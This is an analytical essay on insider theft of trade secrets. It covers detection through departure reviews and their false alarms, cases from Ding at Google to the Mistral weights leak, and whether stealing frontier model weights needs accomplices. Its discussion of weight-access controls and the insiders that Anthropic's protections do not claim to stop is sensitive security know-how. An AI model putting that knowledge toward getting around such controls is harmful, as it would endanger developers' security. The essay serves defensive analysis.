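This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers searched for signs in the files of people they already knew had stolen, and they give no matching figure for lone thieves or honest employees. Many honest employees travel abroad, and some log in from home when they are ill. Most of the leader cases also had no second insider, so no recruited colleague could have reported the theft.

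More signs don't necessarily lead to earlier discovery either. The woman who sent documents abroad did so for almost two years, and the engineer who had gone abroad to lecture sold secrets for more than five. A leader who starts months ahead gives his employer more time to notice but also has more time to steal. Testing CERT's claim directly would require comparing how long each kind of theft went unnoticed, which Moore and colleagues don't report.

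Lone thieves may also leave more traces of their planning now than they did in CERT's cases. An engineer in 2009 would probably have kept his plans to himself, but he might now discuss them with a chatbot. Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* describes a lawsuit by Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, against a former senior engineer. Dorsia alleges that he used a company-paid account with the chatbot Claude to plan his move to a rival, and ignored its warning that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information with him.

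### How the thefts came to light

When CERT could identify who discovered an IP theft, that person was a non-technical employee in 72% of cases. The figure for CERT's whole collection is 11%. The two figures may not be comparable, because the 72% excludes cases where the discoverer is unknown, and the 11% may include them. Moore and colleagues don't report how many cases the 72% covers, or how it divides between the two patterns.

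Some employers learned of the theft from customers or other informants, some from coworkers who reported suspicious activity, and some from the sudden appearance of a new competitor. In several cases the thief exposed himself by using what he had taken. One man demonstrated a slightly modified version of his former employer's product at a trade show, where his old coworkers saw it and alerted the authorities. Daniel would run a similar risk with the contracts, because to profit from them he has to call the hospitals, and any hospital manager may tell his old company about the call.

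Employers can discover a theft this way only if the thief does business openly. If a foreign manufacturer uses a stolen process in its own factory, outsiders see only the finished product. Such thefts are less likely to reach an American court, so CERT's cases probably overstate how often thieves expose themselves this way.

Technical checks uncovered some thefts. Besides the contractor who emailed files to himself, InformIT describes an employee who had given notice. His company's routine audit of web traffic showed that he had sent source code to a server abroad four times. He claimed it was an accident, but the authorities arrested him. In a third case, a researcher had started a new job when his former employer noticed how many documents he had downloaded before leaving. The police arrested him before he could move the information, valued at $400 million, to his new employer's network.

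Hanley and colleagues studied 50 cases and found that email, removable media and remote access were each used in roughly 30% of thefts. These figures date from before 2011. The trade publication TechTarget now lists personal cloud storage and generative AI tools among the most common routes. Hanley and colleagues picked cases likely to have left technical traces, but still warned that monitoring is no guarantee. Many of the traces would have shown only that a theft was under way or already over.

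### Reviewing the last two months

Since many thieves steal shortly before they leave, CERT proposed that employers look more closely at people who are leaving. In Martin's case, the review would work as follows:

1. When he hands in his notice, the personnel department tells the IT department.
2. IT staff go back through the logs of what he opened and copied in recent weeks, and keep checking until he leaves. They find the copy he made nine days earlier.
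3. They report it to whoever is responsible for the scheduler, who judges whether Martin had a good reason to make the copy.
4. If he had none, the company confronts him at his exit interview and may take legal action.

The company can do this only if Martin has already consented to such reviews and accepted that the company owns his work, and if it has kept its logs for long enough.

In their 2013 study, Moore and colleagues asked what percentage of IP thefts an employer could expect to detect in this way. They used the 26 cases with exact dates in which the insider stole before leaving and the employer found out only after he had gone. For each case, they counted the days between the insider's last known theft and his departure. They chose the last theft because they assumed catching a thief at any point before he leaves is good enough.

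They then looked for a mathematical curve to describe the 26 numbers. The best of the five they tried was the geometric distribution, which describes how long one waits for something that has the same small chance of happening every day. Here the waiting runs backward from the day of departure, and the daily chance is 2.049%. The share of last thefts that fall within *d* days of departure is then

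1 − (1 − 0.02049)ᵈ

Moore and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial data sets from this curve. On average, almost exactly 70% of last thefts fell within the final 60 days, and slightly more than 30% within the final three weeks. Extending the review beyond about 130 days added little.

The 1,000 simulated data sets add no evidence to the 26 cases. The formula alone gives 71% for 60 days and 35% for three weeks, so the simulation mostly reproduces what the researchers put into it. The curve also fits the cases poorly. If it were correct, data would depart from it as much as the real cases did only 1.7% of the time. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that the curve is conservative because it makes the necessary review period longer. They may be right, since the curve places 46% of last thefts in the final 30 days, while 56% of the thieves in the 2011 study stole within a month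 of leaving.

Even with a perfect curve, 26 cases would leave a lot of uncertainty. If 18 of 26 thieves (69%) had committed their last theft in their final two months, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 83%.

Moore and colleagues state in their summary that the review can catch about 70% of IP thieves, but that figure is based only on when the thieves last stole. They left the study's second question, whether a reviewer could tell a theft from ordinary work, for later research. If reviewers recognized half of the thefts they reviewed, they would catch about 35% of the thieves.

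The figure also leaves out the 45 cases that the researchers excluded because events happened in a different order or the file didn't record the order. If the review would have caught none of those thieves, and the 22 undated cases resembled the 26 dated ones, it would have caught about 36% of all 93 thieves. The true figure is probably higher, because the review might have caught some of the thieves whose files didn't record the order.

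Companies that sell security software have since quoted similar figures for different periods. Fasoo, citing CERT, says 70% of insider IP theft happens within 30 days of a resignation announcement. Joseph's *Employee Offboarding*, citing a magazine, says 70% happens in the 90 days before the announcement. The 2013 study counts 60 days back from the last day of work. If an employee gives a month's notice, that period starts a month before the announcement, so a company that reviewed only activity from the day of the resignation onward would miss the first half.

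### Harm that starts before the last day

One of the review's three assumptions is that keeping logs takes little work, but constantly examining everyone's logs closely takes a lot. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, of whom 400 leave each year. If it reviews only each leaver's final 60 days, its staff examine about 66 people at any time instead of 4,000. The argument for reviewing only leavers weakens as software does more of the reading.

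Another assumption is that the company has advance notice. The securities firm whose finance team resigned over a weekend had almost none. A review could still have shown what the team had taken, but they would have left before the firm could confront them at an exit interview.

The assumption that matters most is that the main harm comes after the insider leaves. Whether it does depends on what he takes and who is waiting for it:

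| What the insider takes | When the harm starts | What a review at departure can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A customer list for his own new business | When he starts calling customers, usually after he leaves | Recover the list before he uses it |
| Designs that he sends to a foreign company for two years | Soon after the first delivery | Stop further deliveries and provide evidence for a lawsuit |
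| Something that anyone can use or publish at once | Possibly within minutes | Show the company what it has lost |

Moore and colleagues accept that the review does little to prevent harm done before an employee leaves, though it may help with recovery. Even within the last row, some thefts are easier to recover from than others. InformIT mentions a government contractor who stole passwords that gave access to sensitive information. An employer can change stolen passwords but can't make a published formula secret again. Model weights also belong in this row, because a thief can use a copy without first building a factory or winning customers.

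When harm starts with the first copy, the date of the first theft matters more than the date of the last. FTI Consulting's *IP Theft in the Cloud Era* cites a report by the security company Cyberhaven, which found the first measurable signs of data leaving 200 days before an employee's departure. This doesn't contradict the 2013 study, because someone who starts 200 days ahead may still be copying files in his last week. Catching him that week may be early enough to protect a customer list, but a competitor that has used a stolen secret since the first day will already have had it for more than six months.

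Harm could start before an employee leaves, as the case of former Google engineer Linwei Ding shows. According to the Justice Department, his indictment alleged that he transferred Google's secrets to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese AI companies. If so, those companies could have benefited while he still worked at Google. Some thefts involve no departure. The associate who made more than 15 trips to sell secrets for cash kept his job throughout. Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security staff found a hidden recorder two days after an employee allegedly planted it, in a search that no resignation had prompted.

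The departure review works better against lone thieves than against leaders, although CERT expected leaders to be easier to notice. A similar share of each group stole in their last month (52% and 62%). But Martin can't make much use of the scheduler until he starts his new job, while a leader outside the company may receive files from the first week.

### Innocent people under review

In 2013, Moore and colleagues knew of no organization that had tried the review. They expected it to be hard to test because insider thefts are rare and closer scrutiny might lead to false accusations. More recent figures come from security vendors' own data and simulations, neither of which can show how well the review works in a real company.

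The vendors' data suggest that a review would flag many people. *12 percent of employees take IP with them when leaving a job* (BetaNews, 2022) reports research by the security company DTEX. At that rate, a company with 400 leavers a year would find 48 who had taken IP. Many of them probably always keep copies of their work, and the reviewers would have to pick out the few who had taken anything valuable.

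*The Great Resignation linked to a great data theft* (Dissent, 2022) reports Cyberhaven's data on 1.4 million workers, in which 9.4% of employees moved data out over six months. Incidents rose by 83% in the two weeks before someone resigned, to a little less than double the normal rate. If an employee stays for two years and otherwise moves data at a steady pace, only about 3.5% of the incidents will fall in those two weeks. The thefts CERT studied cluster much more closely around departure, perhaps because they were more serious, or because employers look harder at people who have left.

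Simulations give some idea of how many false alarms early detection would produce. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) tests a system in which 25 reviewers, who may be people or programs, recommend what to do about each employee. The test used artificial records from CERT covering 4,000 employees, five of them malicious. At best, the system flagged 28.3% of the malicious employees before any data left (an average of 1.4 people) and wrongly took action against 1.54% of the innocent ones (about 62 people). Two other methods caught almost none in time, and one of them raised its alarms, on average, within about two hours of the data leaving.

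If the company applied the same system only to its 400 departing employees, the system would flag about six innocent people instead of 62. The real number would probably be higher, because people who are leaving have honest reasons to copy files, such as handing over their work or saving family photos.

Reviewers can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but they then take longer to confirm real threats. In the simulations of *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026), stricter requirements cut false alarms from 33.7 per run to 0.2 but slowed confirmation. Adding evidence from emails removed the remaining false alarms and increased the time to confirm a threat from about 53 simulation steps to 83. That delay may be acceptable for a stolen customer list, but confirmation may come too late to matter if the thief can publish the stolen material at once.

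*When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models decoy files that honest employees have little reason to open. It finds that how much evidence a company should require before raising an alarm depends on how harmful a missed theft would be compared with accusing an innocent person. A company with one extremely valuable secret might therefore accept more false alarms, provided that an alarm leads to a quiet check and not to a dismissal.

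Colleagues noticed many of the thefts in CERT's cases, but they can also raise false alarms. *HBEE* (2026), a simulation in which AI agents play the employees, warns that a system that flags whoever coworkers suspect most could single out innocent employees when the real thief adapts to it. It also warns that illness, family trouble, neurodivergence or a change of role can look like the behavior of a thief. An employee whose father is dying, for example, may log in at odd hours, take unexplained trips and avoid questions about his plans. The paper recommends that a person investigate each alert and that an alert never lead to an automatic penalty.

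## Recorded thefts from AI companies

Google did not notice Linwei Ding copying confidential files until about 18 months after he started. His theft is the best documented of those described here and the only one with a jury verdict.

### Linwei Ding and the two start-ups

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps its data centers run AI work efficiently on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips widely used to train AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he avoided immediate detection by copying text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs, and uploading them to a personal cloud account.

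Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). After the trial, they put the total at 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reports. At trial, they relied on 105 of the 1,255 documents as the trade secrets, or about one in twelve.

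Those documents cover Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* lists no model weights among the secrets. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, the prosecution's experts testified that the know-how Ding took would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" of a machine that Google had spent over ten years building.

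Two Chinese start-ups stood to gain. Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Zhisuan was Ding's own company, where he proposed to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips. One Zhisuan document contained a reference to experience with Google's platform, followed by the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The dates below come from the indictment.

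| Date | Event | Days before Ding's last day at Google |
|---|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | First upload | 594 |
| June 13, 2022 | First of several emails from Rongshu's chief executive about the job | 571 |
| May 2, 2023 | Last of the regular uploads | 248 |
| May 30, 2023 | Zhisuan exists by this date | 220 |
| November 24, 2023 | Ding presents Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | 42 |
| December 2, 2023 | He uploads more files, which Google detects | 34 |
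| December 8, 2023 | He signs a statement that he has deleted everything | 28 |
| December 14, 2023 | He books a one-way ticket to Beijing | 22 |
| December 26, 2023 | He resigns | 10 |

A review of Ding's last 60 days at Google, the period CERT proposed, would have covered only the December upload, which Google had already found. Ding told the company's investigator that he wanted those files as evidence of his work and didn't intend to leave. He didn't mention the earlier files or either start-up. Three days after he resigned, Google learned that he had appeared in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It looked further back only after learning this, and its logs still held the uploads from 2022. Ding's public business activity exposed him, as it had the man who demonstrated his old employer's product at a trade show.

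Google also found security footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days in December while Ding was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this so that he would seem to be at work. Nothing in the indictment suggests that the colleague knew about the files.

### What the courts decided about Ding

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Prosecutors relied on his plans to work with two state-controlled entities to show that he meant the theft to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would. They also relied on his application to a government talent program in Shanghai, in which he wrote that his product would help China catch up in computing power.

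Ding made his regular uploads between spring 2022 and spring 2023, but the evidence of his interest in state customers came from the following autumn. At the hearing in June, Judge Vince Chhabria found it very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors replied that Ding had committed the same continuing crime in December 2023, when he downloaded the documents from his cloud account to his own laptop. The judge didn't think they had presented that theory to the jury.

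On June 29 the judge refused to acquit Ding or order a new trial but left the espionage question for later, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On August 20 he threw out all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports.

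The ruling bears on whether Ding had a leader. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as finding no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he meant to give secrets to anyone in it. By late 2023, the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Law360 summarized the ruling as finding that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft.

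On September 1, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller reports that he was also fined $2,500, while Business Today puts the fine at $25,000. The defense had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*). The judge considered the recommended range of zero to six months too low for what Ding had done (Rosen, 2026, *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*).

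Ding is appealing. On October 19, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that the State Department had sanctioned his business network. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) counts five Chinese entities in that network. The government can impose sanctions without a trial, so the sanctions don't reverse the judge's finding or show that anyone directed the theft.

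### Which pattern fits Ding

Under CERT's 2011 rules, Ding would almost certainly be an Ambitious Leader. He was creating a business abroad. He planned for far longer than a month, began copying well over a year before he left, and lied repeatedly, all of which CERT found more often in its leader cases. The published accounts of his case mention no grievance against Google, which also fits the leader pattern.

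Nobody has shown that Ding led anyone else to steal, or that anyone led him to. He used his own access, and the only colleague known to have helped him did so by scanning a badge. Rongshu is the most likely outside influence. Prosecutors said it was trying to hire Ding when the thefts began, though the first email they cite came 23 days after the first upload. An offer usually follows earlier conversations, so the dates don't settle who prompted whom. Even if Rongshu approached him first, that would show only that it wanted to hire him.

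Potential investors in China may have had more influence on what Ding took. Prosecutors told the jury that he uploaded more of Google's documents when these investors wanted more technical detail. The investors may not have known where he got it.

Ding's own account is closer to the Entitled Independent. According to The Wire China, his lawyers said that the files were personal notes to help him retain knowledge of his work at Google, and that he was following a common path for Silicon Valley entrepreneurs. Many engineers do keep such notes, but Ding's job was GPU software, and the secrets included detailed specifications of chips that nothing in the indictment describes as his work. He had also signed an agreement not to keep confidential documents or take up competing work. The jury evidently rejected his lawyers' defense, but Ding may still have felt that the notes were his.

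Which pattern Ding fits therefore depends on which part of CERT's description counts most. He resembles the leaders in his aims, his long preparation and his lies, but he obtained the files as a lone employee, copying what his job let him open. How he obtained them is probably more useful to a company trying to stop the next such theft, because a rule that divided access among several people would have hindered him only where it closed off files he didn't need for his work.

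### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recorder

Alfozan's case, before the same judge, is almost the reverse, because prosecutors accuse him of seeking information he had no permission to hear. He joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that on September 30, 2026, staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a conference room where executives often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. It also alleges that camera footage showed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, though he had no authority to attend the meetings there.

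Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, adds that staff allegedly found a second device in an unattended bag on October 5. The FBI arrested Alfozan four days later, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He, his wife and another relative had tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Alfozan remains in custody without bail and that his trial will begin on January 20, 2027. The judge has said he is worried that the defense isn't receiving all the evidence it should.

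Officials have presented the arrest as a matter of national security and foreign threats, but prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage. They have said he was in frequent WhatsApp contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* quotes their argument that he has "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia". Such ties are relevant to whether a defendant might flee, but they don't show that anyone asked him to record a meeting. When prosecutors made the case public in October, they did not allege a motive or claim that a government had directed him.

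Even if the allegations are true, the case fits the Entitled Independent badly. A man who bugs a room he may not enter isn't taking his own work home, and he is unlikely to think the conversations belong to him. The case also doesn't fit CERT's account of leaders who lack access, because they recruit colleagues who have it. Using a recorder avoids the risk that a colleague will refuse or report the plan. This kind of theft has precedents, since a few insiders in CERT's foreign cases also had no authorized access, but they used other methods, such as bribery.

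The recorder could have captured only know-how. OpenAI has said that nobody took model weights, source code or customer data, and as of October nobody had revealed what was on the encrypted device. The trial may not settle which pattern applies, because prosecutors can prove illegal recording without proving who it was for.

### Anthony Levandowski and the team he took to Uber

For a manager who took both files and colleagues, the nearest example is ten years old. Anthony Levandowski was a senior manager on Google's self-driving car project, which later became the company Waymo. He left in January 2016 to run a start-up, Ottomotto, which Uber agreed to buy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Sentencing Memorandum* (2020) sets out the order of events:

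- About May 2015: he starts talking to Uber, by which time he is dissatisfied with his role at Google.
- December 11: he downloads over 14,000 project files, including designs for lidar, the laser sensors that let a car detect its surroundings.
- December 14: he moves them to his own laptop.
- December 20: he meets Uber's chief executive about the acquisition.
- January 11, 2016: he downloads a 61-page spreadsheet of the project's goals and of technical problems its engineers had solved.
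- January 12 and 25: he holds recruitment meetings at his home. Google employees attend the first, and he hands out offer letters at the second.
- January 27: he resigns without notice.

Prosecutors charged Anthony Levandowski over 33 files. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to stealing one, a spreadsheet, and admitted that he had meant to benefit himself and Uber. Prosecutors asked for 27 months in prison, and the judge sentenced him to 18. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence. Waymo and Uber had settled Waymo's lawsuit in 2018, so no jury decided whether Uber had wanted the files.

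Levandowski looks like CERT's leader because he had a rival business, a competitor waiting and a group of colleagues to bring along. But in CERT's theory, leaders recruit because they lack access, and Levandowski obtained most of the files himself, a month before the first of those meetings. He rarely had reason to use the repository where the designs were stored, so he requested a login, installed the necessary software and used it once. The memorandum doesn't accuse any of the people he recruited of taking files for him.

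He apparently wanted the engineers as staff. The memorandum calls some of them "part of the headcount he had promised to deliver", and reports that several thought they were going to build a company and did not know he had planned all along to sell the start-up to Uber. Of these cases, this one most clearly supports the idea that leaders recruit to staff a business, as the department head at the securities firm may also have done. It also shows that a leader may have to deceive his followers as well as his employer.

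Levandowski also had features of the lone thief. He was unhappy at Google, and dissatisfaction is rare in CERT's leader cases. His defenders argued that the files were his life's work, and prosecutors answered that he had also taken the work of dozens of colleagues. That is a good argument that he had no right to the files, but he could still have felt that they were his, because people on a team can each feel that the product is theirs.

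Prosecutors wrote the memorandum to obtain a prison sentence, so its account of Levandowski's motives needs some caution. He objected that much of it had never been tested at trial, though he didn't claim that the facts were wrong. The prosecutors distinguished his conduct from an ordinary change of job, naming three former members of the project who had left to lead other companies and had no trouble with Google or the police.

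### xAI's lawsuits over people who moved to OpenAI

Two lawsuits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also concern the line between hiring people and obtaining their employer's secrets. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its model Grok. It alleged that he copied confidential files in July, after selling about $7 million of his xAI shares and accepting a job at OpenAI, and that he deleted records to hide this. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The order is a precaution while the case proceeds and doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

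By xAI's account, Li had a new job lined up, copied files from the product he worked on, and resigned within days, timing that resembles the typical Entitled Independent's. His alleged deletion of records is less typical, since few of CERT's lone thieves used explicit deception. The outline of the case doesn't show whether he felt entitled to the files, but he is unlikely to have taken them because he needed money, given his share sale.

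A month later, xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI's employees to get its secrets, including source code and how xAI ran its data centers. If true, this would make OpenAI an Ambitious Leader in CERT's second sense, an outsider who recruits insiders. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had described what its former employees did, but had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI induced them to steal or that they used stolen secrets once they worked at OpenAI.

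CERT's category blurs the distinction she drew. Recruiting an engineer from a competitor is legal and very common. The recruiting company becomes a leader only if it also recruits him to steal, and the usual evidence of hiring, such as recruiters' messages and a generous offer, looks the same either way. Some of the CERT leader cases in which an insider worked with a competitor may have rested on evidence not much stronger than this.

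A group departure does not show that a leader organized a theft. In January 2026, OpenAI announced on a single day that it was hiring two co-founders of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab and a third colleague. AI researchers often move with people they trust, so moving together is not evidence that anyone took files.

### Weights that people gave away

People with permission to hold model weights have apparently leaked them for no gain. In January 2024, someone posted a language model called miqu on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, soon confirmed that it was one of the company's old models and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer that had early access. The leaked copy was quantized, meaning someone had rounded its numbers to shrink the file, and it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help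 a company trace a copy.

This employee was an insider only in the broadest sense, because he worked for Mistral's customer and not for Mistral. CERT does count business partners with authorized access as insiders. No one is known to have benefited except the people who downloaded the file, and the public account includes neither a new job nor a rival company. He may just have wanted other people to try a model he liked. CERT's broader 2011 definition might include him, but he would fit neither of the two patterns.

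A similar leak happened a year earlier. In February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA models with researchers who applied for access. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the weights. The source was most likely someone Meta had approved, but the person's identity and reasons aren't public.

A company gets little warning of such a leak, because the person who leaks needn't plan, recruit or negotiate with a competitor. He also gains nothing that might later expose him. The main deterrent may be fear of being caught (CERT's loop B1), and someone who sees himself as sharing rather than stealing may feel little of that fear.

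### The cases side by side

| | Ding | Alfozan (alleged) | Levandowski | Li (alleged) | Mistral leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken or sought | Designs for AI chips and data centers | Executives' conversations | Self-driving car designs and a planning spreadsheet | Files related to Grok | Weights of an older model |
| Basis for the account | Jury conviction for trade secret theft, under appeal | Criminal charge, trial due January 2027 | Guilty plea on one count, later pardoned | Civil complaint | Statement by Mistral's chief executive |
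| Access | Authorized for his job | None to the room | Requested a login | Had worked on the product | Customer's early access |
| Who was to gain | His start-up, possibly Rongshu | Not alleged | Himself and Uber | Himself or OpenAI, according to xAI | Nobody known |
| Recruited an insider to steal | No evidence | Not alleged | No evidence; he recruited staff | Not alleged | No evidence |
| An outsider asked for the theft | Not shown | Not alleged | Not shown | Not shown | No evidence |
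| Grievance | None reported | None reported | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| Deception | Yes | Hidden recorder | Kept his plans from some recruits | Deleted records | Unknown |
| Nearest pattern | Leader in aims, lone thief in method | Neither, on present evidence | Ambitious Leader, with a grievance | Entitled Independent | Neither |

No insider has been publicly shown to have stolen the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The LLaMA leak comes closest, because Meta's researchers reported that the largest version was competitive with the best models then described in print. But Meta had sent those weights to outside researchers, and nobody has established who passed them on. The lack of a proven case is only modest evidence that such thefts don't happen, because copying weights leaves the original in place. The owner may never notice, and a company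 that did notice might keep the theft quiet.

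## Whether taking model weights or know-how needs a leader

Nobody has publicly proved that an insider stole a frontier model's weights, so any account of such a theft has to start from what the thief would need to do, which is to reach the weights, copy them and find a use for them. Taking know-how is different and often easier.

### One large file and many small secrets

A model with a trillion learned numbers, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its weights as "multi-terabyte" in its February 2026 risk report. The 14,000 pages that prosecutors say Linwei Ding took from Google would come to about 42 million bytes of plain text, at 3,000 characters a page, so the two-terabyte model is almost 50,000 times as large. A developer can use this size to protect the weights. Anthropic, for example, limits how fast data can leave its sensitive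 systems, which makes copying the weights slower and easier to notice.

Weights are valuable because they combine most of what a developer paid for. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the RAND researcher Sella Nevo lists these inputs as computing power, training data and improvements in method. He cites estimated costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who steals the weights avoids these costs and can run the model once they have the computers.

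Know-how isn't kept in one place. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, studies the techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. Some of these are large, such as a custom training pipeline that takes tens of thousands of lines of code. Others fit into a few sentences, such as the attention mechanism central to the transformer, the design behind most language models. Experts told the researchers that an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party, so the most valuable ideas aren't necessarily the hardest to steal.

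Better methods also save money on every later model. According to the same report, they halved the computing power a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who obtained a year of improvements could match the developer's results with about a third of the computing power it would otherwise need.

| | Model weights | Know-how |
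|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In one very large file or set of files | In code, documents, conversations and memory |
| Smallest useful theft | Nearly the whole model | Sometimes a single idea |
| What the recipient needs | Computers to run the model | Computers, data and engineers to train a new one |
| What the recipient gains | One finished model, at once | Better models later, possibly for several generations |
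| Lawful way to get it | The owner's permission | Often, hiring someone who has the experience |

Weights and know-how overlap as targets, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques used to make them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat protecting the weights as the first step in protecting know-how.

Know-how is much harder to classify because of the last row of the table. An engineer who changes jobs is allowed to use his general skills but not his old employer's trade secrets, and he may not be able to tell which is which.

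### Three premises for a leader

The argument that weight theft would follow CERT's Ambitious Leader pattern has three premises:

1. No single employee can reach the weights alone.
2. Where companies divide access, thieves recruit.
3. Weights are worth most to an organization with computers and staff.

If the first two are true, an employee who wants the weights needs an accomplice. The third suggests that a company or government would be behind the theft, since it has the most to gain. If all three are true, the theft would be planned and involve several people, unlike Martin's copying of his scheduler.

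### Who can reach the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024) sets out five levels of security for developers. At level 2, developers keep the weights on servers, never on laptops. A developer at level 3 could probably stop criminal hacking groups and insiders, such as disgruntled employees or senior researchers. Levels 4 and 5 concern attacks by the most capable states.

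Leading developers have since published safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organization that evaluates AI models, found that every policy it studied committed the developer to protecting weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves as models became more dangerous. OpenAI had said in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside the company and its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Such statements don't show how many people inside a company can access the weights.

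Anthropic has been more specific. In October 2024 it planned to stop employees from holding permanent, high-level access to the weights, according to the history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). An employee who needed access would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and accept a time limit. Researchers would get tools that didn't require direct access to the weights. By February 2026, the company reported that a second employee had to approve any request. The first premise therefore describes Anthropic's rules fairly accurately.

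It is less accurate as a description of what Anthropic claims to prevent. Anthropic protects its most capable models under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), but does not claim that these protections stop "sophisticated insiders". It defines these as any insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The term therefore covers ordinary engineers whose jobs involve the weights, as well as trained spies. Anthropic does claim to stop employees who can't reach the weights with their own permissions.

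The exclusion used to be narrower. Until May 2025, Anthropic explicitly left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people a government has recruited or pressured. It then extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and called the change a minor revision. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the release that same month of Claude Opus 4, the first model deployed under the new ASL-3 protections. ASL-3 covers less than RAND's similarly named level 3, which includes insiders with significant access.

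The wider exclusion covers versions of both CERT patterns. Anthropic doesn't claim to stop an engineer who has access and acts alone, or one whom a foreign government has recruited. Most of CERT's IP thieves had permission to see what they took. If weight thieves were like them, most would fall under this exclusion.

They might still fail, because the second approval and the monitoring apply to them too. Anthropic may just be unwilling to promise that these controls are enough. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a cybersecurity blog, notes that the exclusion remained in Anthropic's next report, which stated that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could yet stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers.

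Anthropic recommends a higher standard than it meets. According to thezvi's critical commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company recommends that weight theft not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. thezvi's earlier commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the recommendation covers insiders up to and including the chief executive and refers to RAND's level 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists these standards as recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company has argued it would fall behind if it slowed down to add protections while its competitors did not.

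*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that staff and executives at the cloud companies whose computers run the models may also be able to reach the weights. An approval rule at the developer protects the weights only if those companies are equally strict.

### What a second approver changes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 employees can request access to the weights, and that in any year each has a one in 10,000 chance of deciding to steal them. If one person could do it alone, the company could expect

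200 × 1/10,000 = 0.02 attempts a year

or one every 50 years. Now suppose that the theft needs two willing people. There are 19,900 possible pairs among the 200, and if everyone decides independently, the expected number of pairs in which both want to steal is

19,900 × (1/10,000)² ≈ 0.0002 a year

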